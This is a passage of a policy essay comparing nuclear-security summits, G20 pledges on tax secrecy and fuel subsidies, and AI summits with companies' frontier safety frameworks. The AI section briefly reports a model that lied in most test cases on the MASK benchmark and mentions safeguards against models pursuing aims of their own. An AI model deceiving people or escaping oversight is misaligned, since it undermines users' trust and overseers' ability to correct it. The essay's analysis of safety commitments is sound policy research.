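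The first test came that December, when the IAEA held a ministerial conference on nuclear security. According to Holgate, the governments that had been most active at the summits caused the trouble by returning to old arguments about funding, disarmament and military material. Many people had expected the difficulty to come from expanding from about 50 countries to 170. American diplomats tried to persuade ministers to bring house gifts (voluntary national pledges), with little success. By 2018 Holgate thought working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

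The Contact Group struggled to attract senior officials and went dormant during the pandemic. HSToday's *Countries Commit to Strengthening Nuclear Security Amid Concerns About Global Threats* reported that more than 140 countries adopted a declaration at the IAEA's 2020 conference. In 2024, governments failed for the first time to agree on one. A separate American-Russian initiative against nuclear terrorism, which had grown to 89 members, paused after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and its successor does not include Russia, China or India (NTI). Only two countries have eliminated their weapons-usable nuclear material since 2016.

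NTI's Nuclear Security Index scores countries out of 100, using public information about their laws, practices and stocks. In 2023 the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points (NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*). In the September 2026 edition, according to a Korean-language report by SBS News (2026), the United States scored 66, down 10 points, the largest fall for any country since the index began, and Russia scored 47, down 7. NTI attributes the American fall mainly to the weakened independence of the country's nuclear regulator. Russia had suspended international cooperation and produced more weapons-usable material. Because the index relies on public information, it can't measure how well guards do their jobs, but it does record changes like these.

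The ending of the summits does not explain all of this. Russia's quarrel with the West began to harm cooperation while the summits were still running, and a regulator's independence depends on domestic politics. The easier removals were also finished. In a paper for NTI (2025), Holgate calls the regression partly natural, because many risks were gone for good and the rest needed continuous management. But the December 2016 conference took place before the pandemic and the full-scale war in Ukraine, and it involved many of the same governments. Leaders seem to have been able to make officials finish tasks that had an end, such as shipping out uranium or ratifying a treaty. Vetting staff, updating cyber defences and paying for inspections never end, and after 2016 no leader had to report on them to the others.

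Some countries have kept improving without that pressure. NTI names 12, including the United Arab Emirates, whose regulator publicised the country's fourth place among 48 on protection against sabotage (Gulf News' *UAE jumps to fourth globally in nuclear security ranking* (2026)). Groups of willing countries still use the gift basket. At the 2024 conference, two new statements on nuclear energy and security each had at least 25 signatories.

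The amended convention required a review conference five years after it came into force. The parties held it in 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, and adopted its conclusions by consensus. Later conferences take place only if a majority of the parties ask for them. A majority did, and the next one is due in 2027. Forty-seven countries have still not ratified the amendment.

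## Two G20 promises of 2009: tax secrecy and fossil-fuel subsidies

At the nuclear summits, leaders found it easier to finish a defined task than to keep up open-ended work. Two promises by the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large rich and developing economies, allow a closer comparison. Like the G7, the G20 was not created by a treaty. In 2009, during the financial crisis, its leaders declared an end to bank secrecy in London in April and promised in Pittsburgh in September to phase out "inefficient" fossil-fuel subsidies. By 2017, tax authorities were exchanging details of foreigners' bank accounts under binding agreements. The Pittsburgh promise has produced no common rule. The same governments made both promises within six months, so the make-up of the forum can't explain the difference.

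### A list published on the day of the summit

Holding money abroad is legal, but most countries tax their residents on the income from it. French banks report their customers' interest and dividends to the French tax authorities. Swiss banks did not, so France had to rely on the account holders to declare the income, and few did. According to Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues (2023), in *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, owners hid around 90% of offshore wealth from their tax authorities before the 2010s.

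From the late 1990s, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, asked tax havens to sign treaties for exchanging tax information. Many havens promised to cooperate and then did very little. On the day of the London summit, the OECD (2009) published a progress report listing 42 jurisdictions that had not met its standard. Of these, 27 had committed to the standard between 2000 and 2007, and 15 of those 27 had signed no agreements.

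In London the leaders added a threat. They wrote in the G20's *The Global Plan for Recovery and Reform* (2009) that they stood "ready to deploy sanctions", which they did not specify, against uncooperative jurisdictions, and they drew attention to the OECD's list. The list grouped jurisdictions by a standard that required a government to answer another's requests for tax information whatever its own bank-secrecy laws. G20 finance ministers had endorsed this standard in 2004, so nobody had to negotiate over what the leaders meant. The OECD had put 40 jurisdictions in its top group and 38 in a middle group that had promised to meet the standard but had not yet done so. Costa Rica, the Philippines, Uruguay and the Malaysian territory of Labuan, which had promised nothing, were at the bottom. To reach the top group, a haven needed 12 agreements that met the standard.

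Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland had already dropped their objections to the standard early in 2009. According to ITPA, an association of tax planners, they did so to stay off a blacklist. Within five days of the summit, every haven had committed to signing 12 treaties. BFSB's *Global Forum Releases 4th Level Playing Field Assessment* (2009) quotes the OECD's head, Angel Gurría, who in August called the change "nothing less than a revolution". Havens signed more than 300 treaties between the summit and the end of the year. By May 2011, according to OECD (2011), former laggards such as Andorra, Bermuda and Liechtenstein were in the top group.

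### Where the deposits went

The new treaties were hard to use. A government could request information only about a named taxpayer, and only with well-documented grounds for suspicion. It could not ask Switzerland for a list of its own residents with Swiss accounts. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties, although a single Swiss bank had admitted that over 19,000 of its American clients had undeclared accounts.

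Havens could also easily meet the 12-treaty threshold without giving up much secrecy. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, which have no taxes on residents that such treaties would protect. A haven that signed 12 treaties with large economies could still withhold information from every other country.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, tested what the treaties did to deposits. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects banking statistics from central banks, gave them confidential figures on who held deposits in 13 havens, by country of residence, for each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They could therefore follow French money in Switzerland separately from German money in Luxembourg. For home country i, haven j and quarter q they estimated

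log(D_ijq) = α + β·S_ijq + γ_ij + θ_q + ε_ijq

Here D is the value of the deposits, and S is 1 once the two countries have a treaty and 0 before. The term γ captures anything permanent about a pair of countries, such as distance or a shared language, θ captures anything that affects all pairs at once, such as the financial crisis, and ε is unexplained variation. Johannesen and Zucman estimated the effect of a treaty, β, at −0.1156. Since e^(−0.1156) is about 0.89, a treaty cut deposits by roughly 11%. Companies with no taxes to evade own many of these deposits. If tax evaders own about half, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22%.

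Little of that money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in havens with which it had no treaty, but did not raise them in havens with which it had one. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19.

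After France and Switzerland amended their treaty, a wealthy French client's manager was recorded weighing this choice. He thought it was too risky to leave $160 million in two Swiss accounts or bring it home, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. The money went back to France only after the press published the tapes.

The study covers bank deposits but not shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of foreigners' wealth in Switzerland. The banking statistics also record a French person's account as Panamanian if a Panamanian shell company holds it, and deposits held this way may have responded much more strongly to the treaties. Some owners may have left their money where it was and started declaring it. Swiss data on interest payments showed no sign that the treaties had this effect, since declarations rose just as much among residents of countries without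 a new treaty, but other havens might have been different.

The 12-treaty rule was a measurable commitment, and outsiders could verify that havens kept it, but it measured the wrong thing, because a count of treaties doesn't indicate how much money they cover. Peer review had a similar weakness, since a perfectly drafted treaty between two havens would have passed. The OECD's Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which had 108 members in 2011 according to the OECD, has its members assess one another's laws and treaties. By that November, its reviewers had found that 68% of the 861 treaties signed since 2004 met the standard and 13% did not, and had yet to review the rest.

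### American pressure and the common standard

In 2010 the US Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which put the duty to report on banks rather than governments. Every foreign bank had to report its American customers' accounts each year, without waiting for a request. A bank that refused would lose 30% of many payments it received from the United States. Few international banks could afford that, and a haven's government would have harmed its own banks by stopping them from complying. The law took effect in 2014.

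In 2013 the G20 and the OECD endorsed automatic exchange of account information for all countries, which led to the Common Reporting Standard, announced in 2014. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) describes the standard as "inspired by" FATCA. Banks identify customers who live abroad and report their balances, interest, dividends and proceeds from asset sales to the local tax authority, which sends the information to the customer's home country every year. The standard is not itself binding, so governments gave it force by writing the reporting duty into national law and signing agreements with one another, more than 4,900 of them by October 2022.

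The OECD's figures on what banks reported under the standard grew rapidly.

| Year | Offshore assets reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €5 trillion | Tax Research UK's *Another campaign win, this time to the tune of €5 trillion* (2020) |
| 2019 | €10 trillion, in 84 million accounts | Tax Research UK |
| 2022 | €12.6 trillion | Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* |

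How much credit the G20 deserves for automatic exchange depends on what governments would have done without FATCA. They had spent a decade promoting exchange on request, and in London the G20 promised only to enforce that standard. As late as the early 2010s, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Switzerland over a tax that Swiss banks would have deducted from their clients' income, which would have preserved some secrecy. Automatic exchange became the common policy only after the United States showed it could make foreign banks comply. Without FATCA, the G20 might well have settled for more treaties like those of 2009.

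But FATCA was designed to collect American taxes, so it gave France no information about French residents with accounts in Singapore. To get that information, governments needed a common format, a network of agreements and a way to check that members were taking part. The OECD and the Global Forum already had the members and the experience of reviewing them. According to Scoop's *International Community Continues Making Progress Against Offshore Tax Evasion*, the Global Forum had 161 members by the time of the pandemic. American pressure probably explains why the havens agreed to automatic exchange, and the forum explains why other countries benefited too.

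### How much evasion remains

Rich people kept their money offshore after 2017, but tax authorities can now see more of it. Offshore wealth has stayed at around 7% of households' net financial wealth worldwide since 2001, according to Godar and Vergara.

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers working with the tax administration compared the reports it received from foreign banks with a separate record of bank transfers. A household that sends money to its own foreign account in two consecutive years must have had that account at the end of the first year, so a report should exist. The report was missing in about 30% of such cases.

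Alstadsæter and colleagues, writing for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, applied the 30% figure to the whole world and made three assumptions about how much tax people evade.

| Scenario | Unreported wealth that escapes tax | Reported wealth that escapes tax | Untaxed share of all offshore wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | None | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% |
| Central | 90% | None | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% |
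| High | 100% | 10% | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% |

The central estimate implies that offshore evasion fell by a factor of about three from the earlier 90%, and even the high estimate would be a large improvement. However, the estimates use Danish figures for every country. Denmark has a capable tax administration, and Parrinello warns that other countries may not achieve the same reduction. He also summarises a preliminary analysis by the Observatory's researchers, which found that the wealth reported from tax havens was about 40% lower than estimates of the offshore wealth held there. The remaining sum is large in any case. The charity Oxfam recently put the untaxed offshore wealth of the richest 0.1% at $2.84 trillion, according to *Untaxed wealth of the top 0.1% eclipses assets of the poorest half* (Mealha, 2026).

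Evaders have also moved money into property, which the standard did not cover. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into British real estate. Others exploit the rules on who must report. Leaked data from an Isle of Man bank show that it was not responsible for reporting 81% of the wealth of its clients from participating countries. That duty fell on funds, trust companies and wealth managers, some controlled by the clients they had to report. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to exchanging information on crypto-assets and 50 on real estate, with the first exchanges due in 2028.

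The United States applied the most pressure but has given the least in return. It has not joined the common standard, and American banks do not have to identify the real owners behind company accounts. Godar and Vergara calculate that automatic exchange could in principle cover 76% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth, but only 44% if money held in the United States stays hidden. Poorer countries also benefit less, because governments normally have to supply information to receive it, and many cannot afford the systems this requires. About 37% of sub-Saharan Africans' offshore wealth falls outside any exchange, compared with almost none of Europeans' and North Americans'.

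Some poorer countries have still gained revenue. The Global Forum's members have identified €135 billion in additional tax since 2009, of which €48 billion went to developing countries, according to Forum figures reported by Regfollower.

### The promise made in Pittsburgh

In September 2009, G20 leaders promised "to phase out and rationalize over the medium term inefficient fossil fuel subsidies" while supporting the poorest (G20, 2009). They included the leaders of major energy producers and of countries with large subsidies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet Pittsburgh Outcomes*.

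The leaders did not agree on definitions for the main terms of the fossil-fuel pledge. "Subsidy" could mean selling petrol below the world price, giving an oil company a tax break, or failing to charge for the damage that burning fuel does, and each definition makes a different group of countries the main offenders. "Inefficient" was even vaguer. The leaders associated it with wasteful consumption, but a government can argue that its cheap fuel helps the poor, whom the pledge also protects.

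The leaders also set no date. Before the summit ended, Reuters' *G20 agrees to phase out fossil fuel subsidies* reported from a draft that they would not adopt a firm timetable. They could easily have chosen a date, because they cited research by the OECD and the International Energy Agency (IEA) on the effect of eliminating subsidies by 2020. Eliminating them by then would have cut greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 by 10%, according to IISD's *G20 leaders announce fossil-fuel subsidy phase-out, though details lacking*.

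The leaders asked their energy and finance ministers to work out strategies and timeframes that suited national circumstances. According to the White House, they set up a group of experts in January 2010, and each country began to review its own programmes. Each government therefore decided for itself which of its subsidies to list. Some declared that they had no inefficient subsidies, so they had nothing to phase out.

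Later, pairs of governments volunteered to review each other, beginning with China and the United States in 2016. Outside experts took part, and the published reports gave a clearer picture of each country's subsidies. But governments could avoid review by not volunteering. Reviewers worked largely from the reviewed government's own list of subsidies, and they gave no grades or deadlines. The FATF can put a country it rates poorly on its grey list, but a country criticised for its fuel subsidies faces no comparable consequence.

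### Why the yearly totals mislead

Fuel price subsidies worldwide came to about $300 billion a year at the time of the summit, according to Mason and Ennis (2009), in *G20 Agrees at Pittsburgh Summit on Phase-Out of Fossil Fuel Subsidies*. The IEA's estimate passed $1 trillion in 2022 and fell the next year. These figures are a poor guide to whether governments broke their promise or later partly made up for it.

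The IEA estimates fossil-fuel subsidies mainly by taking the gap between what consumers pay and the world market price, then multiplying it by the amount of fuel they use. The gap widens whenever the world price rises, even if no government changes its policy.

| Situation | World price per litre | Price at home | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.60 | $0.50 | $1 billion |
| World price rises, same policy | $1.00 | $0.50 | $5 billion |
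| World price rises, government raises its price | $1.00 | $0.70 | $3 billion |
| World price falls, same policy | $0.45 | $0.50 | None |

The government in the third row has made its drivers pay 40% more, yet its measured subsidy has tripled. The government in the last row has changed nothing but could report that it had ended its subsidy. Much of the 2022 peak in measured subsidies likewise came from higher oil and gas prices after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though some came from the price caps and rebates that many governments introduced to protect households.

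The OECD adds up individual tax breaks and budget payments, so its figures depend less directly on the world price, but they do depend on other choices, such as which tax rate counts as normal. A fairer test of the Pittsburgh promise would value each year's subsidies at one fixed world price. At $1 a litre, the reforming government in the example has cut its subsidy from $5 billion to $3 billion. But such a test could hold governments to account only if they first agreed on which subsidies to include, which they avoided doing in Pittsburgh.

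### Why one promise went further

Unlike the subsidy promise, the tax promise had both a definition agreed before the leaders made it and a reviewer, the OECD, that could publish the name of anyone who fell short. These features can't fully explain the progress on tax secrecy, because havens had been making commitments to the OECD since 2000 and mostly ignoring them. They signed treaties in large numbers only when the G20 threatened sanctions, and accepted automatic exchange only after the United States had threatened their banks. Cooperation is now weakest from the United States, which nobody is in a position to penalise.

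The two promises also differed in who had to change. In London, the leaders mainly made demands of governments that were not at the summit. Britain was a partial exception, since several of its dependencies are havens, and Jersey's banks lost more deposits than those of any other haven between 2007 and 2011. Within the G20 countries, the people who stood to lose were mostly wealthy tax evaders, whom no politician wanted to defend during a financial crisis. In Pittsburgh, the leaders promised to raise fuel prices for their own voters or to end tax breaks for their own energy companies. Either reform would have benefited their treasuries, but motorists notice higher petrol prices immediately.

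This difference also helps explain why subsidies drew no outside penalty. Swiss bank secrecy cost the US Treasury money, which gave Congress a reason to act alone. Cheap petrol in another country adds to climate change but takes nothing directly from a foreign treasury, so no government had as strong a reason to threaten penalties over it. A clearer text in Pittsburgh would have made broken promises easier to identify, but it probably would not have been enough to make governments keep them.

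## The AI summits and the safety commitments of AI companies

When the G20's leaders acted against bank secrecy in 2009, they had an agreed standard and an organisation that could name the governments falling short of it. Governments had neither when they began holding summits on advanced AI in 2023. They asked the companies that build the most capable models to write their own safety rules and, in 2024, to publish them by a set date. Most of the leading developers outside China did so, and the European Union, California and New York have since required such rules by law. The companies still decide most of what the rules contain.

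The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park in England. That summit and each later one produced a non-binding government statement.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who stayed out | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | No government present | First international declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI |
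| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU, then ministers from 27 countries and the EU | China | Dated promises from 16 companies |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain | Sessions on work, innovation and culture |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | None of the earlier holdouts | First developing country as host |

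The British government said that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. In his Paris speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against heavy regulation. No summit text between Bletchley and New Delhi had the support of both the United States and China. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### What followed from Bletchley's shared diagnosis

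The governments at Bletchley agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, through misuse or loss of control. They were most worried about cyber security and biotechnology. They did not agree on how likely such harm was or what to do about it, and instead commissioned a scientific report.

An international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published its first full report in January 2025 and its second a year later, according to the law firm Wiggin (2026). More than 100 experts guided the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It describes AI's abilities as "jagged", meaning excellent at some complex tasks and poor at some simple ones, and its near-term progress as uncertain. In 1986, the Leesburg papers gave negotiators an estimate of how much each proposed rule would reduce the harm. The panel's reports don't, because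 the panel reviews evidence without recommending policies.

Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and study how to test them. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to give access to their models before release. Almost six months later, three had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

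In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on safety science. AI safety institutes formed a network later that year. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records that in February 2026 the network published areas of consensus on how to run automated tests. The institutes have therefore kept producing shared methods after their governments stopped talking mainly about safety, but no government has to act on a bad test result.

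Ministers in Seoul also promised to work out when the risks from a model become severe. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* noted that their statement lacked specifics. The companies had announced firmer promises the day before.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Nine of the sixteen original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release, and what to do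 if it is.

The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered clauses. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to score the twelve frameworks that companies later published. The criteria do not follow the Seoul clauses, but many of the results are relevant to them.

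| Clause | What the companies promised | What the frameworks contained |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | No company scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet or help design its tests |
| II | Set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain them | All scored below 25% on defining tolerable risk, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measure |
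| III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards, without specifying them in advance |
| IV | Say what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it | Most used phrases such as "may consider" for big steps such as pausing |
| V | Keep improving their ability to do all this | Most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks |
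| VI | Keep to clauses I–V and assign people and money to them | Eight of twelve scored 0% for having an executive risk officer |
| VII | Report publicly on implementation, unless this adds risk or reveals sensitive commercial information | Scores for openness about test results ran from 0% to 77% |
| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | None promised to let outside testers report without interference |

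The basic promise, to have a framework by the start of the Paris summit, was easy to check because it had a deadline. The other commitments are much looser. The strongest wording is in Clause IV, which commits companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", but only if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the company's own thresholds. The company also judges whether they can. The signatories may change their approach if they explain why in public updates.

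Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores need careful interpretation because nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. The scores are also based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more useful for a company's internal risk management than for holding it to account.

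### Who met the deadline

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen companies in February 2025. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, and six received an F, which implies that six companies had complied, four had partly complied and six had failed. The top grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

Four more companies have signed since May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had still published no framework in November 2025. These were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai). A Chinese industry alliance has organised a separate safety commitment for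 companies in China.

Some of the missing companies may have thought that the promise did not apply to them. It covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a company that has fallen behind can argue that it has no such models.

The deadline seems to have prompted some of the other companies to publish. Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI did so in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. But neither the hosts of the Seoul summit nor the French government appears to have assessed the results, so that was left to groups such as the Midas Project.

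xAI's first document consisted largely of placeholders. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by a member of the Midas Project, describes what happened after the company published a fuller version in August 2025. It included an unusually clear threshold, under which xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%.

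An outsider could see the discrepancy within days because xAI had written down a number. Companies with vaguer commitments avoid this kind of embarrassment. Counting published frameworks therefore has the same weakness as the twelve-treaty rule for tax havens, since a company can add to the count with a document that commits it to very little.

### The White House pledges and the Hiroshima questionnaire

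The Seoul signatories also affirmed existing good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and labelling AI-generated content. Most of these came from eight commitments that the Biden White House had obtained from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple in July 2024. The companies also agreed to create or join a forum for sharing safety standards, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

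These commitments had no deadline and no monitoring mechanism. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether companies had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text. The pledge to prioritise research on societal risks, for example, became four indicators, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children. For each indicator, each of the 16 companies got one point if the researchers found enough supporting evidence published by the company by the end of 2024, and otherwise none.

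The average score was 53% (52% in the published abstract). OpenAI scored highest at 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13%, equivalent to four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. The companies had not promised to publish any, except on reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some firms that scored zero mostly do not develop their own models. The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed any company's behaviour, since the larger developers were probably already doing much of what they pledged. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been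 met, vary with a company's business, and require a public report, for example after six months.

The G7 came closer to this. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 members began the Hiroshima AI Process, and that October they issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Organisations answer a common questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, report on their models, handle incidents, label AI-generated content, and invest in safety research and public benefits. The OECD publishes the answers, and about twenty organisations had responded by April 2025.

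A common form lets readers compare companies question by question. Participants in the nuclear summits rejected a common form, which made such comparison difficult. But nobody grades the companies' answers or checks that they are true, and an organisation faces no formal penalty for not replying.

### Promises rewritten by the companies that made them

Gallagher considers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. If a model reached a defined level of dangerous capability, the company would put specific safeguards in place or pause. In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version without the core commitment to pause.

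Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said one reason was that the rule created great pressure to conclude that a model lacked the dangerous capability, because the alternative was a costly slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". On this account, Anthropic was in the second of the two games described at the start, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Gallagher cites the critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

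Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. Several prominent reviewers already had serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because those companies' customers add the safety controls.

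In other cases a company kept the text of its commitments but disputed what it meant. In February 2026 OpenAI classified a coding model as highly capable in cyber security, which, on Gallagher's reading, required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure this ability. Two outside analysts thought the wording was clear. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that no forum exists where AI companies must justify such decisions.

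The Seoul text allowed revisions if the signatories explained them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tested how much a reader could learn from those explanations. He collected every public version of the twelve frameworks and followed 710 promises through twelve revisions. A change was "material" if it altered, for example, a promise's scope, threshold or firmness. For each material change, Zhu checked whether the company's announcement or changelog identified it.

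In their accounts, the companies clearly identified about 36% of material changes and left out 30%. They mentioned the other 34% only in part, for instance by naming the type of promise but not whether it had become weaker. Zhu calls the 30% the lenient rate of silent revision and the combined 64% the strict rate. Of the changes to existing promises, 75% weakened or removed them. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

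Zhu's method may affect these figures. Zhu counted a promise as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, including on Anthropic's own documents. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the 710 judgements individually and changed 56 judgements about whether a company had announced a change, mostly in the companies' favour. No second person coded the texts independently.

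Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit to its scaling policy, and it announced the 2026 change. A company can therefore follow the Seoul rule on explaining revisions while abandoning the kind of promise that clause IV was meant to secure. xAI published four revisions without explaining the changes.

### From Seoul into law

Two of the Seoul promises, to publish a framework and to explain changes to it, have close counterparts in later law.

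| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | California's frontier AI act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish by the Paris summit | Maintain one and supply it to the EU's AI Office | Publish one |
| Revisions | Explain them in public updates | Send each update to the AI Office | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| Legal force | None | Voluntary to sign, but a recognised way to comply with the binding AI Act | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

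New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and Illinois has passed a frontier AI law. The California act covers a company's breach of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A judge would have difficulty finding a company in breach of a framework that says it "may consider" a pause.

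The Seoul summit deserves less credit than this resemblance suggests, because similar efforts were already under way. Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, and six of them had outlined their safety policies for the British government before the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A California bill introduced in February 2024, three months before Seoul, would have required written safety protocols. The governor vetoed it, and the 2025 act is its narrower successor. EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the same day that the companies announced their commitments in Seoul. Its text already required developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks.

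Attendance at the summits doesn't predict legislation either. Britain hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, but has no frontier AI law. The US federal government signed the Seoul Declaration, but in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. California took no part as a state.

The laws and the Seoul commitments therefore seem to share a source, the policies that a few companies were already writing in 2023. Gallagher explains that legislators used these policies because companies understood their systems better than officials did, and because a bill could pass only if it worked with the industry's existing approach. The summit extended the practice from a few developers to twelve and set a deadline. A legislature can more easily require a document that most of the affected companies have already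 published. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, go a little further and say that the EU's code built on the summit commitments. Some of them work for Google DeepMind or helped to run the series, but the claim is plausible because the code's drafters began work after Seoul. Without Seoul, Europe and California would probably still have regulated frontier developers, perhaps with fewer frameworks to draw on.

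In response to the Californian law, which made such promises binding, Anthropic complied closely with the precise part of the law but kept its more detailed promises where no court could enforce them. The company endorsed the bill, but shortly before it took effect published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached. The framework does contain an itemised list of changes and a promise to justify material updates within thirty days, which Zhu finds almost identical to the statute's wording. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list against them.

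Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks the law is stronger for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the right ones. Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write technical rules, but doesn't think the companies should either. She points to American accounting, in which an expert non-profit board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

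### Wide summits or narrow ones

Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The group included Chinese scholars, Bengio, and Julia Morse, whose work on the FATF's grey list appears above. They thought the summit series had succeeded partly because it met regularly without a formal structure, but that it depended too much on each host's ability to organise a large event quickly. They weighed several options for each part of the summits' design. In July 2026, some of the group published a paper on what had happened since (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026).

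| Question | Recommendation, January 2025 | Position, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Core members vote on bids two years ahead, rotating between regions where feasible | Hosts announced up to 2028 |
| Secretariat | A small team that stays from one summit to the next, plus staff from the host | Still ad hoc |
| Membership | A core group of leading AI countries and companies, and a wider second track | Wider attendance, no lasting core track |
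| Agenda | The last, present and next hosts plan together, and the core group sets the agenda for advanced AI | Each host still sets its own |
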